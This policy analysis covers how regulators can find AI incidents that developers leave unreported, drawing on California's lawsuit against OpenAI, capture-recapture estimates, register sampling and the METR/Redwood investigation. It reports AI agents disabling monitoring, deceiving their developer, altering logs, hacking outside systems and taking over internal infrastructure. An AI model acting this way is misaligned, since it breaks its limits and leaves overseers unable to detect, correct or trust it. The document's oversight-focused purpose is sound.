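Anthropic and OpenAI account for seven of the nine cases, but that doesn't show that their models misbehave more often than their competitors' do. A developer that reviews a year of logs and publishes what it finds adds several cases to the list, so it may seem worse than a developer that reviews nothing.

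The record for recent months is also misleading, because incidents that take longer to become public are still missing from it. Suppose that ten incidents happen every month from May to October, and that half become public after one month and half after four. By the end of November, the public knows about all 30 incidents from May to July, with an average delay of two and a half months, but only 15 of the 30 from August to October, each with a delay of one month. Incidents seem to have halved and disclosure seems to have become faster, although neither has changed. The short delay in the September chatbot case may reflect OpenAI's better monitoring, but slower cases from September will not have come out yet.

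Some incidents may leave no evidence for the developer to find. According to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). An agent that did so before breaking into another company's systems could keep its developer from detecting the break-in, which would then become known only if the victim noticed it.

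### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models, and of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing".

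The state also says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, about two-thirds of the known incidents had not been made public. No court has tested the state's allegations, which it makes "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts that a plaintiff does not know directly.

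The incidents the state describes include attacks on outsiders such as the code repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, a takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and cases in which agents reached the internet during tests or misused shared software services. These differ greatly in seriousness. Bonta's press release calls the Hugging Face breach "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", but Rijo points out that the complaint counts more than 80 losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outside parties.

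The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It claims that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents". If this is true, the state knows roughly how many events there were but not what happened in most of them.

### Why the gap is not a count of withheld reports

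The 27 incidents are those that OpenAI made public, whereas a withheld report is one that the developer owed to an authority. Subtracting 27 from 80 therefore does not show that OpenAI withheld at least 53 reports. A company can report an incident to Cal OES confidentially without telling the public. It can also tell the public without filing a report, so a withheld report could concern one of the 27.

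The lawsuit also uses "loss of control" much more broadly than SB 53 does. The state applies the phrase to agents that did something their developer had not authorised, but SB 53's loss-of-control category requires a death or bodily injury. Developers may have had no legal duty to report most of the undisclosed events.

Suppose the true total was 85, which leaves 58 events that were not public. The breakdown below is invented.

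| Type of undisclosed event | Number | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the second draft in the section on drafting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reached the internet from a sandbox and did nothing more | 45 | No | No |
| Agent broke into an outside system, with no injuries | 12 | No | Yes |
| Agent deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, inside the company | 1 | Only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

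On these figures, OpenAI failed to file at most one report that SB 53 required for the 58 events, and none if it reported that event to Cal OES confidentially. Under the broader trigger, it would have had to report 12 different events. The number of violations that the gap between public and private totals could represent therefore depends on which events the law requires companies to report.

The totals also depend on how a company counts. OpenAI could record the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents as one loss of control, as several on different days, or as hundreds. If the public total groups events that the private total lists separately, part of the gap comes from that difference in counting. Some events may also have been under review when the state sued.

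The gap still matters because an outsider who relied on OpenAI's public statements would have known of about a third of the events OpenAI had identified, and could not have judged whether the rest were trivial. The state got the larger figure from an investigation that began after a breach had made headlines, not from an incident report.

### OpenAI's response

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem all the large AI developers have found. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and openly since July to understand the problem. In a statement to the Associated Press, he cited its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals.

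He has a point about other companies, since four of the nine cases involve Anthropic or Google and a fifth involves Meta. But that is a better defense against the charge of unusually bad testing than against the charge of misleading the public.

Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that Pusateri also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the state. He said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach. The briefings do not contradict the state's complaint about documents, because a company can brief the state and still withhold the underlying records.

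Severity is harder to assess. The state points to the Australian intrusion, which Myrow describes as a hack of a health statistics portal. The complaint refers, more alarmingly, to foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". Access to individual patients' records would raise very different concerns from access to aggregate statistics, so a regulator would need to know which the agent could read before comparing the case with Hugging Face.

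On 16 September, after the breach, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. OpenAI itself defined this trigger for telling the public, and it is a broad one. Two months later, more than 50 incidents were still undisclosed, according to the state's figures. OpenAI may not have intended the framework to cover older events, or it may have judged many of them clearly insignificant, but outsiders cannot tell unless it publishes something about them.

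### Does the suit rely on SB 53?

The two causes of action in California's lawsuit against OpenAI are violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and the creation of a public nuisance. Neither is a claim under SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes allegations about safeguards, company culture and obstruction, but none that OpenAI missed a deadline to report to Cal OES.

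SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. That law forbids "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of another statute. Whether the state uses SB 53 in this way is unconfirmed.

Bonta could have brought a claim under SB 53 over a missing report. He may have decided against it because Cal OES had already said the breach did not meet the threshold, or because a claim about misleading statements was easier to prove. His choice does not show that OpenAI complied with SB 53.

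The penalties are modest if a court counts each incident as one violation. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. For 80 violations and the two named OpenAI entities, that comes to $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for one missing report. The total would be far higher if a court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is seeking a court order to make the company's testing safer. Either could cost OpenAI much more.

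The case was still at an early stage on 22 November, when Bonta defended it in his weekly newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its Hugging Face records, according to Myrow, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". A settlement before trial could keep much of that material from the public.

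## Comparing developers' reports with outside records

A regulator can look for missing reports without suing a developer or entering its offices, by comparing the reports it has received with outside records. For example, when an AI agent breaks into another company's server, that company may have a record of the break-in, and so may a cloud provider, a researcher or a journalist. If the regulator finds such a record but no matching report, it can ask about that specific incident.

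### Where outside records come from

After a break-in, the victim usually has the best record. Its logs may show when somebody logged in, what network address they used, and which files they opened, but rarely whose agent it was. A cloud provider may be able to link the address to the customer who rented the machine, but it has normally promised its customers confidentiality. Some developers run models in their own data centres, so no outside provider has a record.

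People also notice faults that automated monitoring misses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services, and monitors detected the rest. One reason for the gap is that the monitoring was immature, since nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. People also raised fewer false alarms, which made up 6.6% of their reports and 11.0% of the monitors' alerts.

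These figures don't show how many incidents outsiders found, because "people" includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. Only 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely involved bad output from a model. The rest involved failed deployments or poor performance.

Public databases are easier to get than private logs, but most of what they contain comes from the press. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found only two databases that tried to capture all publicly known AI harms, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Both relied on members of the public to submit media reports. If an incident appears in both, the two entries may therefore come from the same article.

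Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, want governments to combine three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a simple way to submit what they had seen. Each kind misses incidents when used alone. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting left gaps and produced data that researchers could not compare. A single authority would therefore set minimum requirements for all three.

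A hybrid system is meant to give a fuller picture of AI harm. It would also help a regulator find incidents that developers had withheld, because victims or employees could report them. The regulator would need to record who sent each report, since a single merged list wouldn't show which incidents the developers had omitted. In California, the law doesn't require Cal OES to read the public's reports, so it could compare them with developers' reports only if it chose to read them.

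### Matching records to reports

Suppose a state has adopted the second draft trigger from the drafting section, which covers break-ins by models that a developer is running. In one year, the state receives 40 reports, each about one incident, and its staff collect 90 outside records of possible break-ins.

The first step is to put the records into a common form that lists the date, the affected system, what the intruder did, any network addresses or account names, and how the person who made the record learned of the event. The last item shows whether the record is independent of the developer. For example, a blog post based on the developer's press release can't reveal an incident the developer hid.

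Next, the staff merge duplicates. In September 2023, the AI Incident Database had 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, about five per incident. News articles about the same break-in are fairly easy to group, but it is harder to decide whether a series of break-ins is one incident or several. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem in the field. A workable rule for our state would be to count one incident for each organisation whose systems an agent entered, and to require developers' reports to name each organisation. Without that requirement, a developer could file one report about an agent that entered five companies, and four of the break-ins would seem unreported.

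The staff must then judge whether AI was involved. An intruder that sends hundreds of commands a minute might be an AI agent or an ordinary script. Gomez and colleagues attach a confidence level to this judgement, and some incident databases mark a cause as "known" or "potential". A regulator should keep the uncertain cases at this stage, because a victim often can't tell what attacked it and the developer may be the only one who can.

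Suppose the 90 records turn out to describe 42 possible incidents. The staff compare each of these with the 40 reports. Some invented examples show what they might find:

| Outside record | Closest report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A freight company logs an intruder at 23:40 on 3 March | An agent entered "a logistics server" on 4 March from the same network address | Match; the dates differ because of time zones |
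| A newspaper reports on 20 March that AI hacked a freight company | The same report | Duplicate of the freight company's record |
| A library finds that somebody altered its catalogue very quickly on 9 March | None | No match; AI involvement uncertain |
| A researcher's decoy server records an agent using a published password on 15 March | An agent used a published password on 15 March, but the report names a different server | Possible match; ask the developer |

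A shared network address or stolen credential is much better evidence that two records describe the same incident than a similar description is. Dates are less reliable, even when everyone reports honestly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form asks for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection without defining them, so the "end" could be when the developer fixed the system or when the harm stopped. Staff who required identical dates would miss many true matches.

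In this example, 12 of the 42 possible incidents match a report and 30 do not.

### When a matching report is incomplete

A report of an incident isn't necessarily accurate. The best-known example is a crash on 2 October 2023 involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. A hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian, stopped, then started moving again and dragged them about 20 feet.

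Companies that test driverless cars have to report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. At the time, they had to file a report within one day and an update on the tenth day, describing what happened before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 records that Cruise filed both reports without mentioning the dragging. Cruise first reported it on 3 November, a month after the crash. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about it from the start. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty and amended its reports on four other crashes.

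A regulator that checked only whether Cruise had reported the crash would have found nothing wrong. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from the company. The video came from Cruise rather than an outside source, and Cruise supplied it before filing the one-day report, but the case still shows why staff need to compare the details of a report with other evidence. If an AI agent broke into a computer system, they could check whether the developer and the victim agree on how long the agent had access, what it took and whether it altered anything.

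The settlement also required Cruise to report how many vehicles it operated and how many miles they drove. A regulator can use such figures to see whether a company reports unusually few crashes for the miles it drives. An AI regulator could similarly ask how many hours a developer's agents ran with internet access. A low incident rate would not by itself prove underreporting, but it would be a reason to ask more questions.

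### Asking about incidents with no report

For each of the 30 incidents without a report, the staff send the developer the time, the network address and a short description. They ask whether its models were involved and how the developer checked. If no one knows whose agent it was, they ask every developer. They should also withhold a detail, such as the name of a file the intruder copied, to test whether a developer has found the event in its logs.

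Suppose the answers are as follows:

| What the developers' answers show | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No frontier developer was running the system involved | 7 |
| A developer's model was involved, but the event did not meet the trigger | 5 |
| A developer's model was involved and the developer had not noticed | 13 |
| The developer knew of a reportable event and had not reported it | 5 |

Only the last five are withheld reports, but the regulator has also learned of 13 reportable events that the developers had missed. Under the second draft trigger, the regulator's question gives each of those developers reason to suspect an incident, which starts the 72-hour reporting period.

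The answers could be false. A developer could claim to have only just found an event it already knew about, and outside records could not disprove this. The records would still have forced the developer to either admit the event or lie about it.

### Estimating the incidents on neither list

After removing the 12 incidents that the trigger did not cover, the state has a list of 40 incidents that developers reported and a list of 30 that outsiders recorded. Twelve incidents are on both lists, so there are 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents. The state can estimate how many more are on neither list by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals.

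A biologist might catch and tag 40 fish, release them, and later catch 30 more. If 12 of the 30 have tags, the biologist concludes that the first catch included about 40% of the fish in the lake. The 40 tagged fish are then 40% of the total, so there are about 100. In general:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

For the state, this gives an estimate of (40 × 30) / 12 = 100 incidents. The two lists together contain 58 incidents, which leaves about 42 that appear on neither. With lists this short, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. One standard method gives a 95% range of about 75 to 145.

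The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- **Both lists cover the same events.** If the outside list ran for 12 months and the reports for only nine, some incidents could not appear on both.
- **Every entry belongs on its list.** If the staff had left in the 12 incidents that the trigger did not cover, the estimate would have been (40 × 42) / 12 = 140.
- **The matches are correct.** If the staff had missed two true matches, the estimate would have been 120. If they had made three false matches, it would have been 80.
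- **The lists are independent.** An incident on one list must be no more or less likely than any other to appear on the second.

The last assumption will rarely hold for AI incidents, because a dramatic break-in is likely both to get into the newspapers and to be reported by the developer. Suppose eight of the 12 shared incidents made national headlines, and both lists include every incident that did. Of the more obscure incidents, developers reported 32, outsiders recorded 22, and four are on both lists. The estimate for these is (32 × 22) / 4 = 176. Adding the eight well-known ones gives 184 instead of 100. The first estimate was too low because the well-known incidents increased the overlap, making the lists seem more complete than they were.

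A regulator can estimate the numbers of well-known and obscure incidents separately in this way, but the smaller numbers make the result less stable. With five obscure incidents on both lists instead of four, the estimated total would be about 149, and with three it would be about 243.

Incentives make the problem worse, because a developer has most reason to report an event that outsiders will probably discover anyway. The incidents missing from its reports will therefore tend to be missing from outside records too, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate could instead be too high if an event on one list were less likely to appear on the other, for example because developers reported break-ins confidentially and persuaded the victims not to talk to journalists. I expect the first effect to be larger, so I would treat 100 as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

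The 42 unseen incidents can't be counted as withheld reports, because the developers may not have detected them. The estimate can show a legislature that the reports are seriously incomplete, but it doesn't identify any incident that an official could ask about.

### Workplace injuries

The United States has two large sets of records of workplace injuries. Employers report injuries to an annual survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and state compensation systems hold injured workers' claims. Like developers' incident reports, the survey depends on what the company chose to record, whereas a compensation claim usually exists because a worker was hurt and needed money.

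Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, linked individual cases in workers' compensation records and the BLS survey for six states between 1998 and 2002. They estimated that the compensation systems missed more than 180,000 injuries that kept people off work and that the survey missed almost 340,000, according to a later summary in *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments Made*. About 69,000 injuries appeared in neither. An earlier Michigan study they cite estimated that the survey captured only 32% of injuries and illnesses and the compensation records 66%.

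A BLS review, *Examining evidence on whether BLS undercounts workplace injuries and illnesses* (2008), cites estimates that the bureau's survey misses 20% to 70% of all cases, but notes that other researchers dispute them. Nestoriak and Pierce (2009), in *Comparing Workers’ Compensation claims with establishments’ responses to the SOII*, re-examined Boden and Ozonoff's comparison for the bureau. Such comparisons are difficult partly because the two systems have different rules. For example, the BLS survey leaves out farms with fewer than 11 employees, so a compensation claim from a small farm would have no match even though its owner had done nothing wrong. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if it compared reports made under a narrow legal trigger with a database that covers every kind of AI harm.

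*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* uses the same method on two much larger lists. The lists had 70,063 and 44,075 injuries, and 31,189 were on both. The simple formula gives about 16,000 injuries on neither list. The researchers estimated 13,522 after adjusting for workers' age, sex and country of birth to make the assumption of independence more plausible. The under-reported share was 50% higher among workers in insecure jobs than among those in standard ones. AI incidents that affect small organisations could likewise be under-reported more often if those organisations are less able than large ones to detect a break-in or less willing to complain about it.

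There is some evidence that the method works when the records are good. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* compared estimates from two Norwegian registers of deaths at work with the number of deaths researchers found in four registers, and the results agreed. But a death at work is hard to overlook and normally leaves official records, whereas many AI incidents leave none. Even for deaths, the Norwegian registers differed in what they counted as an accident.

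### Late reports about medical devices

A regulator can look for late reports using the reports alone if they state when the developer learned of the incident. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, comparing the date the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report.

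| Time taken to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports are known to have missed the deadline, and 1,004 of these concerned deaths. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could have concentrated on a few companies. *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, BMJ Group's press release about the study, gives a higher total of over 1.2 million, which includes reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time.

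This kind of check misses incidents that were never reported. It also relies on dates that the manufacturers supplied, so a company that entered a later date would seem more punctual than it was. An editorial published with the study therefore called for active surveillance using data from patients' routine healthcare, which would be an outside record.

California could not run even this check on the information that SB 53 requires. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but the report has to give the date of the incident and not the date of discovery. Cal OES would have to ask for the discovery date on its form.

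### Incidents that leave no outside record

All these methods need somebody outside the company to have noticed something. How likely that is depends on the type of event:

| Event | Who outside might have a record | What the record may lack |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another organisation | The victim, or a cloud provider | Which developer's agent it was |
| A chatbot harms many users slightly | Users, doctors, journalists | Proof that the chatbot caused the harm |
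| A model helps someone plan an attack | The user, or later the police | The conversation, if the user deleted it |
| Someone steals a model's weights | The thief, or anyone who later finds a copy | When and how the theft happened |
| An agent takes over its developer's own systems | Usually nobody | Everything |
| A model deceives its developer | Usually nobody | Everything |

The last two rows show the most serious gap. When agents took control of OpenAI's internal software store in July 2026, no outside company had lost anything or received an unexplained login. Capture-recapture can't fill this gap, because the estimate leaves out any kind of incident that neither list can contain. Using developers' reports as one of the lists would help only if developers reported internal events as readily as external ones, and they have less reason to report internal events.

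This gap includes California's deception category. An employee could report such deception voluntarily, which is a good reason to include employees in a system like the one Dixon and Frase propose. If no employee does, the only evidence is in the developer's own records.

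## Inspecting developers' records for withheld reports

When a model deceives its developer or takes over the developer's systems, usually only the developer has a record of it. Somebody from outside has to read that record to learn whether the company should have reported the event. No AI law now in force describes how to do this. The procedure proposed below borrows from financial auditing and from METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI in August 2026.

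### A register of events

An inspector first needs a list of the decisions to inspect, so the law would require each developer to keep a register of every event its staff considered reporting, including those they ruled out. METR has asked for something similar, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

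Each entry would give:

- when somebody first noticed the event, and who it was;
- the model involved and what it did;
- where the logs are;
- who made the classification decision, and when;
- which element of the trigger the event did not meet, and the evidence for that.

The last item is the most useful. Suppose an agent forges an administrator's credential inside its developer's network, and the developer records the incident as "not reportable, nobody hurt". That reason does not address SB 53's deception category, which requires no injury, so the inspector knows at once to ask about that category.

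Staff should open an entry in the register as soon as somebody raises an event, before anyone makes a decision about it. Otherwise, an alert that an on-call engineer dismissed would go unrecorded. The law also has to specify which events need an entry. Requiring one for every automated alert could add thousands of entries a day, while requiring one only for "serious" events would let the developer decide which events to record. A list of specific acts would avoid both problems. It could follow the trigger for unauthorised access in the section on drafting, extended to cover the developer's own systems.

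Staff should also add corrections as new, dated lines instead of overwriting old ones. Each month, the developer could send the regulator the number of entries in the register and a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing about the events, but an inspector could use it later to check that nobody had rewritten the register.

### Preserving the evidence

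A register entry is the developer's account of an event, so the inspector needs the underlying evidence too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, identifies three kinds of information that help explain an incident: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper recommends that developers retain this information and give it to investigators on request. An inspector looking for withheld reports would also need the staff's messages about the event, which show what the company knew and when.

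Developers routinely delete many logs to save space. Once an event enters the register, they should keep its logs until an inspector has had a chance to sample the event. If inspections are annual, that means keeping the logs for well over a year.

The model itself can be evidence. METR could not query the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test how the model behaved under slightly different conditions. A law could require developers to keep an encrypted copy of the model and let inspectors run it in a secure environment.

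### Sampling the "not reportable" decisions

A register might contain thousands of entries, too many for an inspector to read closely. The inspector can instead draw a random sample of the decisions that an event was not reportable. The inspector, not the developer, should draw the sample, and only after the developer has handed over the complete list.

Let w be the share of these decisions that are wrong, and n the number in the sample. The chance that any one sampled decision is right is 1 − w, so the chance that all of them are right is (1 − w)^n. The chance of finding at least one wrong decision is therefore:

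1 − (1 − w)^n

If 2% of the decisions are wrong, a sample of 149 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.98^149 is about 0.05. Rarer errors need larger samples:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the register is much larger than the sample. If the register has only 500 entries and ten are wrong, a sample of about 130 is enough.

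If the inspector finds no errors among the 149 records, the error rate is probably below 2%, but a register of 5,000 entries could still contain almost 100 wrong decisions. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong decision they see. If they recognise only 70%, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to about 88%, and they would need to check 213 records to bring it back to 95%.

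Random sampling is a good way to find careless classification, but it will probably miss a single concealed event. If a developer has wrongly ruled out one event among 2,000, a sample of 149 has a 7% chance of including it. An inspector should therefore read every entry about the most worrying kinds of event, such as forged credentials or disabled monitoring, and sample the rest.

### Reclassifying events and interviewing staff

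Two reviewers who do not work for the developer would independently classify each sampled event. They should see the evidence but not the developer's decision, which could influence theirs. If they disagree with each other, a third reviewer decides the classification.

Some disagreement with the developer is inevitable, just as the health officials in Haustein and colleagues' test often disagreed with the experts. Suppose the reviewers reach a different answer from the developer on 12 of the 149 decisions, and only two of these are clear errors. Seven might depend on what "materially increased" means, which would be a reason for the regulator to publish guidance. The other three might depend on facts that the developer learned later, and may show that it should have reopened its decision at that point.

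Two errors in a sample of 149 is a rate of 1.3%, which suggests about 27 wrong decisions in a register of 2,000. With so few errors, the true number could plausibly be between about 3 and 95. The inspector could say that the developer had withheld two reports, but would need a larger sample to say much about the rest of the register.

Interviews help explain the errors and tell an honest misreading from deliberate concealment. The inspector would talk separately to the person who noticed the event and the person who ruled it out, and ask whether anyone had disagreed. Asking every interviewee which events they would expect to find in the register can also reveal ones that are missing.

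The inspector should choose whom to interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said of talking to employees, "They tell you what you're missing."

Finally, the inspector follows up each discrepancy. If one team made both errors, the inspector would read all of that team's decisions. If an engineer remembers an event on 3 March but the register dates it 20 March, staff messages may show which date is right, and so whether the reporting period had already ended. The developer would have to file any missing reports.

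### Events that nobody entered

To find events missing from the register, the inspector has to start from the raw logs and check whether each relevant event has an entry, because even a large sample drawn from the register cannot include them. Financial auditors do the same when they start with delivery notes and look for the matching sales in a company's accounts.

METR used a version of this test to check whether OpenAI had given it enough data. It drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

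Purely random checks work less well on a developer's logs as a whole, because almost everything in them is harmless. If one agent run in 100,000 contains a reportable event, a sample of 149 runs has about a 0.15% chance of including one. The inspector would do better to search for particular traces, such as new administrator accounts or connections to unfamiliar outside addresses, and then compare a sample of the results with the register. But the search can only find the kinds of event its author thought of. Logs of AI agents' actions may also be unreliable, since agents can sometimes alter or disable them, as METR warned in an October post on its list of updates.

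An inspector can also test whether events reach the register by arranging a harmless one. For example, an agent could log in to a decoy server with a planted password, without the monitoring staff knowing in advance. In related work, METR staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A developer with such gaps in its monitoring could honestly record every event it detects and still omit serious ones.

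### What METR and Redwood could examine

The METR and Redwood investigation is the closest thing to an inspection of this kind that has a full public account. OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July 2026. The three investigators planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, over three visits.

They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' raw reasoning. They asked to speak to OpenAI researchers who were studying the incident, and talked to nine in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to rely on OpenAI to supply the data they asked for.

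For the first two visits, METR's team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a broader set of 1,196, which led METR to revise its report significantly. If the inspection had ended on schedule, METR would have described the attack from a small, unrepresentative selection.

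The team also had far too much to read, so it delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and METR did not notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. A government inspector should at least check the work with a model from another source. The developer would object to sending its logs to a competitor, but it and the inspector might both accept an open-weight model running on the inspector's own machines.

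OpenAI set the period under investigation as the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face occurred on 13 July. Nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as only 7 to 13 July.

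The investigators answered seven agreed questions about the models, their instructions, and what the agents did and why. They agreed not to examine:

- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were;
- how far the agents had compromised security;
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to prevent another;
- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
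- how training had produced the behaviour.

The agents' earlier message boards and their later takeover of more OpenAI systems were also out of scope.

These limits excluded most of what an inspector would need to find a withheld report. The investigation covered the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which fell within the 18 days, but not how well staff had dealt with them. The 18 days ended a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, so the investigation could not establish when OpenAI discovered a reportable incident, if there was one. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the report was good but left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". OpenAI's own report covered some of this, but METR did not see it before publication and did not verify it.

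METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and METR could say whether it thought the redactions removed anything important. It reported no important omissions beyond those it marked. The terms were better than in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams to publish.

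METR stood by its conclusions, but it also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. An investigator who depends on an invitation will always have this worry, whereas an official with a legal right to enter would not.

### Who can inspect now

No existing arrangement gives an inspector everything in the procedure above.

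| Arrangement | Legal force | Access | Independence | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Binding, with fines | Documents, information and the model | High: a public authority decides | Unconfirmed |
| Illinois audits | Binding from 2028 | Evidence of compliance with the safety framework | Moderate: the developer hires an outside auditor | No |
| California's 2026 auditor laws | Binding, but mainly about auditors | Probably none to incident records | Depends on the rules for auditors | Too recent |
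| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Close to an employee's for METR, less for others | High for METR, lower for paid evaluators | Yes, since October 2026 |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Voluntary | Selected models, data and staff | Limited by OpenAI's control over access | Began in November 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not settled | Each company arranges its own auditor | OpenAI cites it as a reason for its assessments |

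Prosecutors have an additional route once they open a case, which is how California's Attorney General obtained his count of OpenAI's losses of control.

Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That could include a register of incidents and the reasons for ruling events out. If the answers are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can request access to the model through an interface or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading answers. However, neither article expressly lets officials enter a company's offices or choose employees to interview. Article 92 is better suited to testing what a model can do than to reviewing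 decisions staff made months earlier.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit whether they comply with its safety framework requirements, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Since the framework must explain how the company identifies critical safety incidents, an auditor could check whether staff followed that process. KPMG does not mention any duty for the auditor to reclassify events that staff ruled out. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days and sends the redacted copy to the state. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. An official who suspected that a developer had withheld an incident report would want to see the full version first.

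California's 2026 laws SB 813 and AB 1405 concern AI auditors. As introduced, AB 1405 would have created a public list of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct, and SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Neither original bill would have given officials a right to read incident records, though the final laws may differ. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but a list of auditors could be useful if a later law required developers to choose one from it.

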